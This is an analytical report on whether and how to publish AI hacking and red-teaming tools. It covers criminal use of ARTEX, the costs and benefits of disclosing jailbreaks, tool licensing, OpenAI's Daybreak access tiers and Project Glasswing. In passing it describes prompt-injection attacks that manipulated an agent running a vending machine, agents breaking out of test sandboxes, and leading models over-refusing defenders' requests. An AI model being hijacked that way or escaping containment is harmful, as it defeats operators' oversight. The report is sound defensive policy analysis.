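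Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and exploit the most profitable flaws they know about. His figures rule out a doubling of attacks but are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. They are reassuring for anyone who publishes flaws along with fixes. They are weaker evidence about giving a tool to everyone, because in Project Glasswing the defenders had the tool and the attackers, as far as Mosk knew, did not.

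### Criminal use of AI hacking tools

ARTEX is free software that uses AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for authorised testing. The FBI warned in November that various attackers had been using it since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). In one series of attacks, they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) adds that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly carried out with ARTEX.

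The evidence that criminals use ARTEX is strong. The FBI, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have linked it to attacks, and Amazon recorded ARTEX agents operating on decoy systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The scale of the damage is less certain. Infosecurity Magazine reported that an attack on users of ConnectWise, a backup software company, gave access to more than 2,250 of their customers' systems. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) described the 2,250 as attempted sign-ins, and iAfrica cited a security firm that had identified at least 162 successful break-ins. The FBI also said that some attackers got privileged access to a network in under three hours, but IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) noted that this was the fastest case, not the average.

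It is harder to say how many of these attacks would have happened without ARTEX. Meyers told ABC News that such tools exploit the same types of weakness as human hackers, but faster and against more targets. The tools also often fail. Microsoft counted more than 111,000 login attempts in one day of an ARTEX attack and saw none succeed. The South Korean institutions lacked basic protections, such as a second check at login, so a competent hacker might have got in without AI.

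Some attackers also do well with ordinary AI products. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in attacks on six organisations in late June 2026, before ARTEX came out. ARTEX therefore isn't responsible for all AI-assisted hacking, though it may have made such hacking possible for people who couldn't have done it with a programming assistant. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, found that skill still largely determines how much AI helps them. Both could be true if ARTEX helps beginners a little but experts much more.

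Anthropic predicts that, as AI-assisted hacking becomes common, the most dangerous attackers will differ from others less in what they ask a model to do than in the tools they build around it to link the stages of an attack. If so, publishing a well-made tool of this kind would give other attackers what sets the most dangerous ones apart.

The developer of ARTEX removed it from public view on 8 October because of the misuse. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the developer also said no further versions would be released. But in early November, researchers could still find more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet, and people were sharing copies, adapted versions and a paid edition.

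The evidence about similar tools is weaker. People downloaded Villager, another AI penetration testing tool, more than 10,000 times within a few months of its July 2025 release. The security firm Straiker told ITPro that attackers were already using it, but the download count doesn't show how many of those people were criminals. SC Media's *Mounting downloads of AI-based Villager pentesting tool raise threat worries* mentions a report by another firm, Check Point, that attackers had used a second tool, HexStrike AI, to exploit software flaws. Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* links a third tool, CyberStrikeAI, to an attacker who broke into hundreds of firewalls.

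All these tools use AI to attack ordinary computers. They show what can happen when anyone can download an automated attack tool, but they aren't evidence that criminals misuse tools like garak, which test AI models. Many criminals may not currently need tools that test models. Cisco Talos found that attackers rarely used sophisticated techniques to get past a model's refusals, because much simpler methods usually worked. In one case where a model did refuse, the attacker switched to a version without restrictions, which completed the task. The FBI found that most of the attackers' copies of ARTEX ran on Chinese models, which were cheap and had few visible safeguards. In one threat report, Google said it had seen no direct attacks on leading AI models by advanced hacking groups, although companies and researchers often tried to copy the models.

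A criminal who can get past a model's safeguards without help gains very little from a public collection of jailbreaks. This may change as safeguards improve, because a list of the few methods that still work would be much more valuable.

### How flaws in AI models differ

Attack tools for AI models also raise problems that the history of ordinary software doesn't settle. The most important is that many AI weaknesses have no clean fix. A programmer who finds a mistake in code can usually correct it, and the exploit stops working. A developer who finds a jailbreak can add a filter or train the model to refuse that request, but a slightly different request may still succeed. A stricter filter may also block nurses or security staff who have good reasons to ask.

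One weakness may also affect several models. Developers train their models on similar material with similar methods, and researchers have found inputs that work on models from more than one company. A tester who reports a jailbreak to only one developer may therefore leave its competitors exposed, along with businesses that build on the competitors' models. Ordinary software has the same problem when many products contain the same component, but its maintainers can issue one patch for all of them.

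A third difference is that once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall it or make them install a safer version. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model may not help criminals much, since anyone with the skill to retrain it can remove its refusals anyway. It is more likely to put organisations that use the model honestly at risk. For example, if a small firm's email assistant runs on an open-weight model, an outsider might use a published weakness to make the assistant reveal private data. The firm would have to add its own protection or change models, and may not have heard about the weakness.

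Some differences favour defenders. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so when OpenAI improves a filter, every user gets the improvement at once. By contrast, Cyentia Institute found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days to fix half of those in their Linux and SAP products. A company that runs its own model can fix a flaw much faster, if it knows how.

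### A calculation for a single flaw

Suppose a tester finds a flaw that attackers could exploit, and the developer won't fix it unless she makes it public. If she publishes it together with a tool for exploiting it, the developer may fix it, but more people will be able to attack in the meantime. A simple formula compares these effects:

net benefit = *r*·*b*·(*T* − *t*) − *r*·*a*·*t* − (1 − *r*)·*a*·*T*

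Here *r* is the share of such flaws that developers fix after publication, and *t* is how many months a fix takes. Without publication, attackers would exploit each flaw *b* times per month on average. Publication adds *a* exploitations per month until there is a fix. *T* is the number of months considered.

The first term is the number of exploitations that the fixes prevent. The second is the number of extra exploitations while people wait for a fix, and the third is the number of extra exploitations of flaws that nobody fixes. The result is the average number of exploitations that publication prevents per flaw. If it is negative, publication causes more exploitations than it prevents.

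With invented values of *b* = 0.02, *a* = 0.05, *t* = 2 and *T* = 24, the net benefit if developers fix 90% of flaws is 0.396 − 0.09 − 0.12, or about +0.19. Publishing 100 such flaws would prevent about 19 exploitations over two years. If developers fix only 30%, the net benefit is 0.132 − 0.03 − 0.84, or about −0.74, so publishing 100 flaws would cause about 74 extra exploitations. Most of the harm comes from unfixed flaws, because attackers can use the published tool against them for the full two years.

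The two effects balance when *r* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*) × *T*/(*T* − *t*), which is about 78% with these values. The invented rates are high for ordinary software. Mosk found that before Project Glasswing, attackers exploited about 1.9% of the participating organisations' flaws within three months of disclosure. But making both *a* and *b* ten times smaller would only make the result ten times smaller. Its sign would stay the same, because it depends on how large *a* is relative to *b*.

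The two sides disagree about this comparison. If attackers already know most of the flaws, publication might increase exploitation by only a quarter, and it would do more good than harm if developers fixed more than about 22% of flaws. If publication increases exploitation fivefold, as the Cyentia Institute found for detections in its first volume, developers would have to fix at least 87%. That rate is plausible for ordinary programming errors in a well-run product but seems very optimistic for jailbreaks.

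The formula oversimplifies. It treats every exploitation as equally harmful, although persuading a chatbot to insult someone does far less harm than getting its help to make a weapon. It assumes that a fix works completely and reaches everyone at once. It adds up flaws as if attackers could exploit them all, whereas Mosk's results suggest that attackers may already know of more flaws than they can use. It also leaves out the benefits of other people learning about a flaw. A hospital may switch to a safer product, and researchers may find a defence that works against a whole class of flaws.

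An attack tool will also keep finding new flaws, including in products that don't exist yet. If developers run it before they release a product, they can remove flaws that attackers would have found. Otherwise, attackers may be the first to run it. The case for publishing a tool is therefore best where developers commonly use it and can fix what it finds.

Finally, the formula applies only to failures that somebody would want to exploit. Criminals gained nothing, for example, when Ramaswamy and colleagues published their finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated severe asthma attacks. For failures like this, *a* is practically zero, and publication can only help. Much of what independent testers look for, such as bias, false news and bad medical advice, is of this kind.

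### Delay, partial publication and telling developers first

Besides publishing everything or saying nothing, a tester can tell the developer privately, publish everything after a delay, or publish what she found without the tool. The table compares these choices using the same invented values as before. The third row assumes a three-month delay, and the last row assumes that publishing a finding without the tool causes a tenth as many extra exploitations as publishing it with the tool (*a* = 0.005).

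| What the tester does | Net benefit if developers fix 90% | Net benefit if developers fix 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the finding and the tool at once | +0.19 | −0.74 |
| Tells only the developer | +0.40 | +0.13 |
| Tells the developer, then publishes everything after three months | +0.29 | −0.60 |
| Publishes the finding at once but not the tool | +0.38 | +0.05 |

Telling only the developer comes out best in the table, but that result depends on the assumption that developers fix just as many flaws without public pressure. Ransbotham and Mitra warn that people may not see the urgency without it. When publication gets 90% of flaws fixed within two months, private reports do at least as well if they get at least 42% fixed in the same time. They do worse if developers ignore most of them, as a company might if the flaw harms people who aren't its customers.

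Delayed publication is a compromise that gives developers time to fix a flaw but keeps pressure on them, because they know it will become public. Cyentia Institute also argued for extra time after the patch, so that customers can install it before the details come out. It praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, for adding 30 days. Delayed publication works well when developers can fix most flaws, but when they can fix only 30%, a three-month delay merely postpones most of the harm.

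For flaws without a clean fix, it would be better to keep the deadline for publishing but reveal less. If testers waited for a fix, a developer could keep an embarrassing flaw secret by not fixing it. Once the deadline has passed, the tester could describe what the model did, how often it failed and how serious the consequences might be, without releasing the inputs or software that made it fail. The public would then know about the problem, and the developer would still have a reason to work on it.

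Withholding the tool also prevents other researchers from repeating the test and makes it easier for a developer to dismiss the result. The tester could reduce this problem by giving the tool to a few researchers who have no ties to her or the developer and letting them publish whether they got the same result. Even a short description may help skilled attackers work out where to look. This risk seems acceptable for most jailbreaks, since skilled attackers would probably find one anyway, but for biological weapons even the description may need to stay private.

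Telling the developer first is harder when the same weakness affects several companies' models. The tester has to contact all of them, and each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. If she tells only the largest companies, their smaller competitors may not learn about the weakness until they are attacked.

A researcher who finds a way to attack an open-weight model can't privately warn everyone at risk, because nobody has a list of all the organisations that run a copy. Telling the developer may make the next version safer, but it doesn't protect a firm whose email assistant runs on the current one. Only a public warning can reach that firm. The warning should describe the danger and how to guard against it, but leave out the attack tool.

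## How have the makers of testing tools controlled who can use them?

Most makers of AI testing tools let anyone use them. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 tools, and anyone can download ten of them for free, including Inspect, PyRIT and garak. The other six are commercial products, and only one has published prices, which go up to $1,499 a month, not counting custom deals. A few makers ask users to behave responsibly, set conditions for a service they run themselves, or keep their most dangerous material private.

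### Tools that anyone can download

The British government released Inspect, a platform for testing AI models, in May 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had written it for its own tests and for other people's. According to the government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the aim was to let start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments test models in a consistent way. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said she had approved the release. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also wanted to give something back to open-source AI projects that had published their own data and code.

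OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) argues that open release allowed more global collaboration than the institute could have achieved otherwise. OpenUK promotes open technology, so one would expect it to take this view, but some evidence supports it. AISI reported in June 2026 that more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect and that other government bodies had adopted it. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then gave up its own evaluation software because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its test-running platform on top of Inspect.

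Apollo and METR already had skilled staff, so these examples show that a shared tool saves experts from duplicating work, but not that it turns newcomers into testers. AISI has also tried to help newcomers, with a collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations and, since June 2026, an *Engineering Playbook*. The playbook covers the less visible parts of a serious evaluation, such as running untrusted code safely and tracking every request to a model.

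Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, after its own red team had used it, and said it wanted to help other organisations find risks in their AI systems. Derczynski and colleagues, who introduced garak in a 2024 paper, pointed out that the same answer may be a security weakness in one setting and harmless in another. That is a good reason to give the tool to people who know the setting. The software company Red Hat, for example, publishes Aracan's guide *Red team your AI model with garak* (2026) for firms that have built an internal chatbot on an open-weight model.

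Inspect and PyRIT use the MIT licence, and garak uses the similar Apache 2.0 licence. Both let anyone use, change and resell the software for any purpose, as long as they keep the copyright notices. Nobody checks who downloads the tools or why. The maker's only real decision is whether to publish, and that decision is hard to reverse. The developer of ARTEX withdrew his hacking tool, but copies kept circulating. Publishing in stages therefore makes sense. AISI released its playbook two years after Inspect, and has still made only parts of its research software public.

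### An ethical-use policy without legal force

Some makers publish a tool and then regret how people use it. KL3FT3Z, the pseudonymous maintainer of the free benchmark redteam-ai-benchmark, described such a case. The benchmark scores how well AI models answer questions about attacking computers. Security teams need this information if they want a model's help testing their own networks.

In *Red Team AI Benchmark v1.9.0*, KL3FT3Z reported three ways people had used the benchmark over the previous year. One researcher tested 30 models and argued for using AI in defence, which was the benchmark's purpose. Some model publishers cited high scores as proof that their models would get past safety filters. Someone else copied the benchmark into a closed-source attack toolkit and left out the material about defence.

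KL3FT3Z responded by adding a sentence to the project's description asking people to use the benchmark in authorised red-team laboratories, commercial security assessments, research and education. The licence is still MIT. KL3FT3Z conceded that "we cannot prevent misuse with an MIT license", but intended the policy to be "professionally enforceable" through peer review, hiring decisions and the opinion of other researchers.

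This kind of pressure works on people who have a professional reputation to lose. A security consultant may hesitate to ignore the policy, and a company's lawyers may ask whether a planned test complies with it. The pressure doesn't stop an anonymous criminal, who doesn't need to publish results or apply for a job.

KL3FT3Z also argued that the new version made misuse harder to justify because it records which rewordings of a question it tried and which one worked. Researchers can use this record to check one another's results. But the record stays on the user's computer, where an attacker can delete it or keep it as a list of what worked.

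A stricter licence would not have helped much, and it would probably have meant more paperwork for honest testers. Some AI developers use licences that forbid harmful uses, and a maker could sue someone who broke the terms. But she would first have to find out who they were, and people could keep using any version she had already released under the MIT licence. The usual definition of open source also excludes licences that restrict particular uses, so some universities and firms might avoid the tool.

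### Conditions on a hosted tool

Makers have more control over tools that they run on their own computers. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed service that attacks a customer's AI application and reports the weaknesses. The service is available only to enterprise customers, who may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test. They need OpenAI's written permission before using it to look for flaws in open-source or other third-party code.

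OpenAI chooses its customers and can stop serving anyone who breaks the rule, so the rule is much easier to enforce than an ethical-use policy. Checking whether customers are telling the truth is harder, and OpenAI's page does not explain how they would prove that they own an application or have permission to test it. An enterprise customer has signed a contract and would be easy to trace, which probably deters most abuse, but a dishonest employee could still submit someone else's software.

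The rule also excludes most independent testers, since they test other people's systems. Ramaswamy and colleagues could not have used such a service to study ChatGPT Health without OpenAI's authorisation. The requirement for OpenAI's own permission is stranger, because a hospital that wants to check an open-source component of its patient assistant must ask OpenAI even if the component's developers would welcome the test. OpenAI may want to spare volunteer programmers large numbers of unverified reports, but it could do that by restricting how customers report flaws rather than what they examine.

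On the same page, OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, a free testing tool that anyone can download, to people who want open-source red teaming. An attacker whom OpenAI turned away could download it too. The conditions therefore keep OpenAI from helping him directly and keep him from using whatever the paid service does better, but he can still do automated red teaming.

### Tools and test questions that makers keep private

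OpenAI has not let anyone outside the company use its strongest attack tool. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models, mainly with instructions hidden in the material they read. Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and a group of defending models for resisting them. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

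OpenAI said it kept GPT-Red separate from its products to keep the abilities it had trained into the model from reaching attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, wrote more dramatically that OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to let anyone else near it. Outsiders cannot apply to use GPT-Red, and the restriction holds unless someone steals or leaks the model.

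The case for keeping GPT-Red secret is fairly strong. It could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5, and many businesses will run older models for some time. It also succeeds far more often than people do, so the argument that attackers already have something as good is less convincing than for garak.

But secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the test in which, OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. The model was trained against GPT-Red and should do well against it, so the figure is weaker evidence of how it would cope with an attacker who thinks differently. Other developers' models haven't had this training, which helps OpenAI's sales but leaves the people who use those models less protected.

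OpenAI could reduce these drawbacks without releasing GPT-Red by running it against another developer's model on request and sending that developer the results. It has already done something similar on a small scale. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that used software from Andon Labs to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and it cut the price of an expensive item and canceled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published its account.

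Test questions need protection because some are dangerous in themselves, and because any test loses its value if the model has seen the questions in training. For a test on biological weapons, the marking guide may be more dangerous than the questions, since anyone who obtained it would have the answers without needing the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that experts write guides listing what a fully correct answer must contain, so that another AI system can grade the replies.

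AISI divides its staff into groups, each with a list of members, and gives people access to sensitive material only if they need it. It uses code names for the companies it works with and for each pre-release test. It also wants developers to promise not to log its questions, and tries to explain its results to them without revealing its full methods. AISI decides who sees what and can enforce its rules through its own security procedures. Access depends on staff role, and outsiders have no general way to apply for it.

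Keeping test questions secret from developers mainly protects the test's accuracy. In the secure enclave test of Gemini, the owners of the private questions chose whom to work with, as AISI does. A private test set therefore gives outsiders' results more weight but does not let many more outsiders test.

Few people can find the mistakes in a private test. AISI warns that automatic grading can be wrong and that nobody should draw strong conclusions from automated tests alone. An error in a private test's marking guide may last for years, whereas any of the thousands of people who use a public test may notice one. Owners could let a few outside specialists inspect the questions and publish their assessment. If the questions are secret only to protect the test's accuracy, owners could also publish each set after replacing it.

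### State controls on hacking tools

Governments have tried to control hacking tools as well, and security researchers have repeatedly had to persuade them to narrow the rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In 2013 its members added to the list products for creating or operating *intrusion software*, which gets round a computer's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. The members were mainly worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

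The new controls also covered the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software. A researcher who explains to a foreign software maker exactly how to exploit a flaw in its product may be passing on such knowledge. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to put the controls into effect, but researchers and technology companies objected so strongly that it never adopted them. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose flaws or respond to cyberattacks. The United States adopted its own rules in 2022, with a broad exception for cybersecurity exports.

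The Wassenaar controls also don't apply to software in the public domain, so a tester needs no licence to publish an attack tool openly online but might need one to send it privately to three colleagues abroad. This gives testers a reason to publish a tool even when sharing it privately would be more cautious. It is unclear how far the controls cover attacks on AI models. Software that makes an AI agent hand over private files might fall under them, but a list of questions that leads a chatbot to give bad medical advice almost certainly does not.

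In 2007 Germany made it a crime to prepare for data theft by making, obtaining or distributing a computer program whose purpose is to commit it. Some researchers took their tools offline or moved them abroad. The head of a security company, a lecturer and a computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected their complaints in 2009 but interpreted the law narrowly. The law covers a program only if it was written or altered with criminal use in mind, and being useful to criminals is not enough. Under that interpretation, a German developer can publish a tool like garak without much fear of prosecution.

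British law goes further in one respect. Since 2008 it has been an offence to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't intend that use. Anyone who publishes a popular attack tool can be fairly sure that somebody will misuse it. Prosecution is less likely under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, which requires prosecutors to consider whether the tool's sole purpose is crime and whether many people use it lawfully. But this guidance protects a small developer less than a clear exemption in the law would.

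This offence may also discourage developers from disclosing misuse. If a British developer announced, as KL3FT3Z did, that someone had built her work into an attack toolkit, she would be condemning the misuse but also leaving evidence that she knew about it. She might be legally safer saying nothing, and others would then know less about how criminals use such tools.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

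A free tool can also change owners. Promptfoo lets developers write tests for an AI application, attack it automatically and repeat the tests whenever the application changes. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company behind the tool and build its technology into Frontier, a platform businesses use to create AI agents. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 of them every month, and that its users included teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gave a much lower figure, just over 30, but on either count many testers depend on the tool.

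Promptfoo's users had an obvious reason to worry about OpenAI's plan to buy it, since they use the tool to test models from OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI promised to continue building the open-source project, and Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that it would keep supporting models from many providers. Neither promise covers how long this will last or which features will stay free.

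So far both companies have done what they said. Promptfoo still carries the MIT licence, and its developers were still updating it in November. In June OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its own evaluation product, OpenAI Evals, and advised customers to move to Promptfoo. That gives OpenAI a good reason to maintain the tool, since its customers now need it.

The licence covers the software that people download, but some of Promptfoo's tests also need a service that runs on the company's computers. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains what this involves:

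| How the tester uses Promptfoo | Who writes the attacks | What Promptfoo's computers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, without her own account at a model provider | Promptfoo | A description of her application, her email address and, for grading, the attacks and the application's answers |
| Her own account at OpenAI or another provider, for tests that allow it | That provider's model | Usually only statistics about use, which she can switch off |
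| Tests for harmful content, bias, medicine or finance | Promptfoo, even if she has her own account | At least a description of her application and the test settings |
| The paid version for installation on a company's own network | The company's own computers | Nothing |

Before OpenAI bought Promptfoo, the tool's documentation already listed tests for bias, medicine and finance that would not run without Promptfoo's service. OpenAI now owns that service. If a researcher uses Promptfoo to compare how OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots treat different groups of people, a company that belongs to OpenAI writes the questions for both.

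There is no evidence that OpenAI has biased any test in its own favour, and it would risk a scandal if it did. But a small change could unintentionally bias a test, for example if the service came to rely on attacks that OpenAI had already trained its own models to resist. The researcher could catch a crude bias by reading the questions she receives, but she might not notice that a whole type of attack was missing. OpenAI may also learn from the application descriptions what its customers and critics plan to test.

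Testers have some ways to protect themselves. Microsoft offers a scripting tool that includes Promptfoo and turns off the hosted service that writes attacks by default, but testers then lose the tests that depend on it. A large company can pay for the version that runs on its own network, but an academic who studies bias probably can't, and bias is one of the subjects that require the hosted service.

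If OpenAI abandoned the free tool or made it worse, the MIT licence would let other people copy the last good version and keep developing it. They would not get the hosted service, so they would have to find models that will write hostile questions, pay for the computing and keep the tests up to date. For scale, Promptfoo had 23 employees when OpenAI agreed to buy it. For now, a tester who publishes findings about OpenAI or its competitors would do well to repeat the most important tests with a tool that none of those companies owns, such as Inspect.

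## Who may use the AI models that are best at hacking, and who decides?

Most testing tools, such as garak and Inspect, are ordinary programs, but the best AI models are now testing tools too. OpenAI searched the Firefox browser with GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla had already used several earlier AI models to make the browser safer.

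A model that is good at hacking can also test the software around AI systems. In controlled tests, agents running on GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models broke out of isolated environments similar to those developers use to contain AI systems during testing. OpenAI then patched its software, tightened its network restrictions and reported flaws to the makers of the affected products.

A tester who can't get OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has to use a model that finds fewer flaws or refuses to look for them. A company that decides who may use its best hacking model therefore also decides who can test software, including AI products, to the highest standard. OpenAI gives thousands of people different levels of access after checking who they are. Anthropic gave its hacking model to about 50 organisations.

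### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

AI companies' filters often can't tell whether a request to find weaknesses in code comes from its programmer or an intruder. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading models were refusing many requests from defenders. OpenAI decided to consider who was making the request.

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in which individuals who passed an automated identity check would meet fewer refusals when doing security work. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only programme. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for its models, aimed at teams with "a proven track record" of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

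In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added more levels (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). People at the highest level could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could analyse a finished program without its source code. That would help a hospital, for example, which usually has its suppliers' programs but not their code. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) added that the American and British government institutes had received the model for evaluation. It also named the first four recipients of credits (Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits), all of which already specialised in software security.

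In August OpenAI reorganised access into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the outer filters that block security requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, though the model itself can still refuse. Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives an idea of how much the level matters. OpenAI wrote a set of requests for advanced hacking work and counted how often each model carried them out. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, did so 95.0% of the time. Passing the identity check for Blue therefore made almost no difference for this kind of work. But OpenAI chose requests it expected general models to refuse, so the figures don't show how much Blue helps with everyday work such as checking code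 for mistakes.

By late November 2026, OpenAI's help page set out these terms for some of its main models:

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Normal safeguards | Normal safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Normal safeguards | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals |
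| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, but only with separate approval |

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that Daybreak customers got it in September, before its wider release. Anyone with a suitable account can now use Astra with its normal safeguards. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rates Critical, is much more limited. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI was starting with a small number of approved customers because the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if the wrong people got it. OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers.

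### What OpenAI means by "democratized access"

OpenAI lists "democratized access" first among the programme's principles. It wants to make its security tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". It also wants to avoid arbitrary decisions by using clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, which it plans to automate. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quoted OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

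This is a fair description of the lower level. An automated identity check can treat a student and a bank's head of security alike and handle thousands of applicants. The description doesn't fit Red nearly as well. According to OpenAI's help page, access depends partly on the intended use, the risk, and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An identity check can't measure that ability, so OpenAI has to judge it, and is likely to favour applicants whose work is already well known.

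OpenAI's first choices fit this pattern. Of the 17 participants it named in April, eight were banks or investment firms, and the rest included large technology and security companies such as Cisco, NVIDIA and CrowdStrike. OpenAI said it would learn from these firms how to build the checks it needed before letting in smaller teams. This is a reasonable way to start, but it means the best-protected organisations got help first.

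OpenAI has also restricted individuals' access to the upper level. In August it described both levels as available to approved individuals, but by November they could apply only for Blue, although OpenAI had made a few exceptions. A lone researcher can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from Astra, OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users too.

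The programme's users and the public also have no say in how it works. OpenAI writes the criteria, applies them and handles the complaints, so "widely available, subject to OpenAI's approval" would be more accurate than "democratized".

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release. Axios reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting access. By June, R&D World was reporting roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Apple and Google.

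The partners named so far make or run software that a great many people depend on, so Anthropic appears to have chosen them largely for their reach. That makes sense when there are so few places. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits without using Mythos. But software benefits only if someone tests it. The maker of a booking system used by thirty clinics is very unlikely to be among the 50, and neither Mozilla nor Apple will test that system for the clinics.

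Anthropic and its partners reported that in the first month Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws across all the partners. Mozilla said it had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with the model's help, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

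All these numbers come from companies with an interest in the programme's success. Attackers may not be able to use every flaw that a model flags, and Axios noted that some security experts doubted whether many of the flaws AI finds are new or easy to exploit. Mosk found a sharp rise in disclosures among Glasswing organisations, which is better evidence that Mythos helped them find a lot of flaws.

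OpenAI's numbers for GPT-6 Cyber need similar caution. Help Net Security reported that researchers had used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, TechCrunch called the 948 flaws "potential issues", and CyberScoop said the owners had patched everything. Help Net Security, however, said only that Mozilla had fixed many of the Firefox flaws.

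Access to Mythos Preview has widened only slightly, from about 40 organisations to about 50. In the autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* still described it as unreleased. People outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards on its other models, and to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue.

### A lone researcher, a small firm and a foreign applicant

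A lone researcher has little chance of using Mythos Preview unless she works for one of the partners. She has a better chance with OpenAI. To apply for Blue, she must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key for signing in. She must then pass the identity check. She doesn't need a university or an employer, which is an improvement on many of the proposals for protecting researchers.

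A small firm can apply for Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Persona, an outside company, first verifies the business, and then OpenAI checks whether it is eligible and suitable. The firm may test a client's systems with the client's explicit permission, but it may not share its access with the client or build it into a product. If OpenAI also approves the firm for GPT-6 Cyber, the firm must connect only from approved internet addresses. A three-person firm may have to learn how to set this up, whereas large companies have staff who do so routinely.

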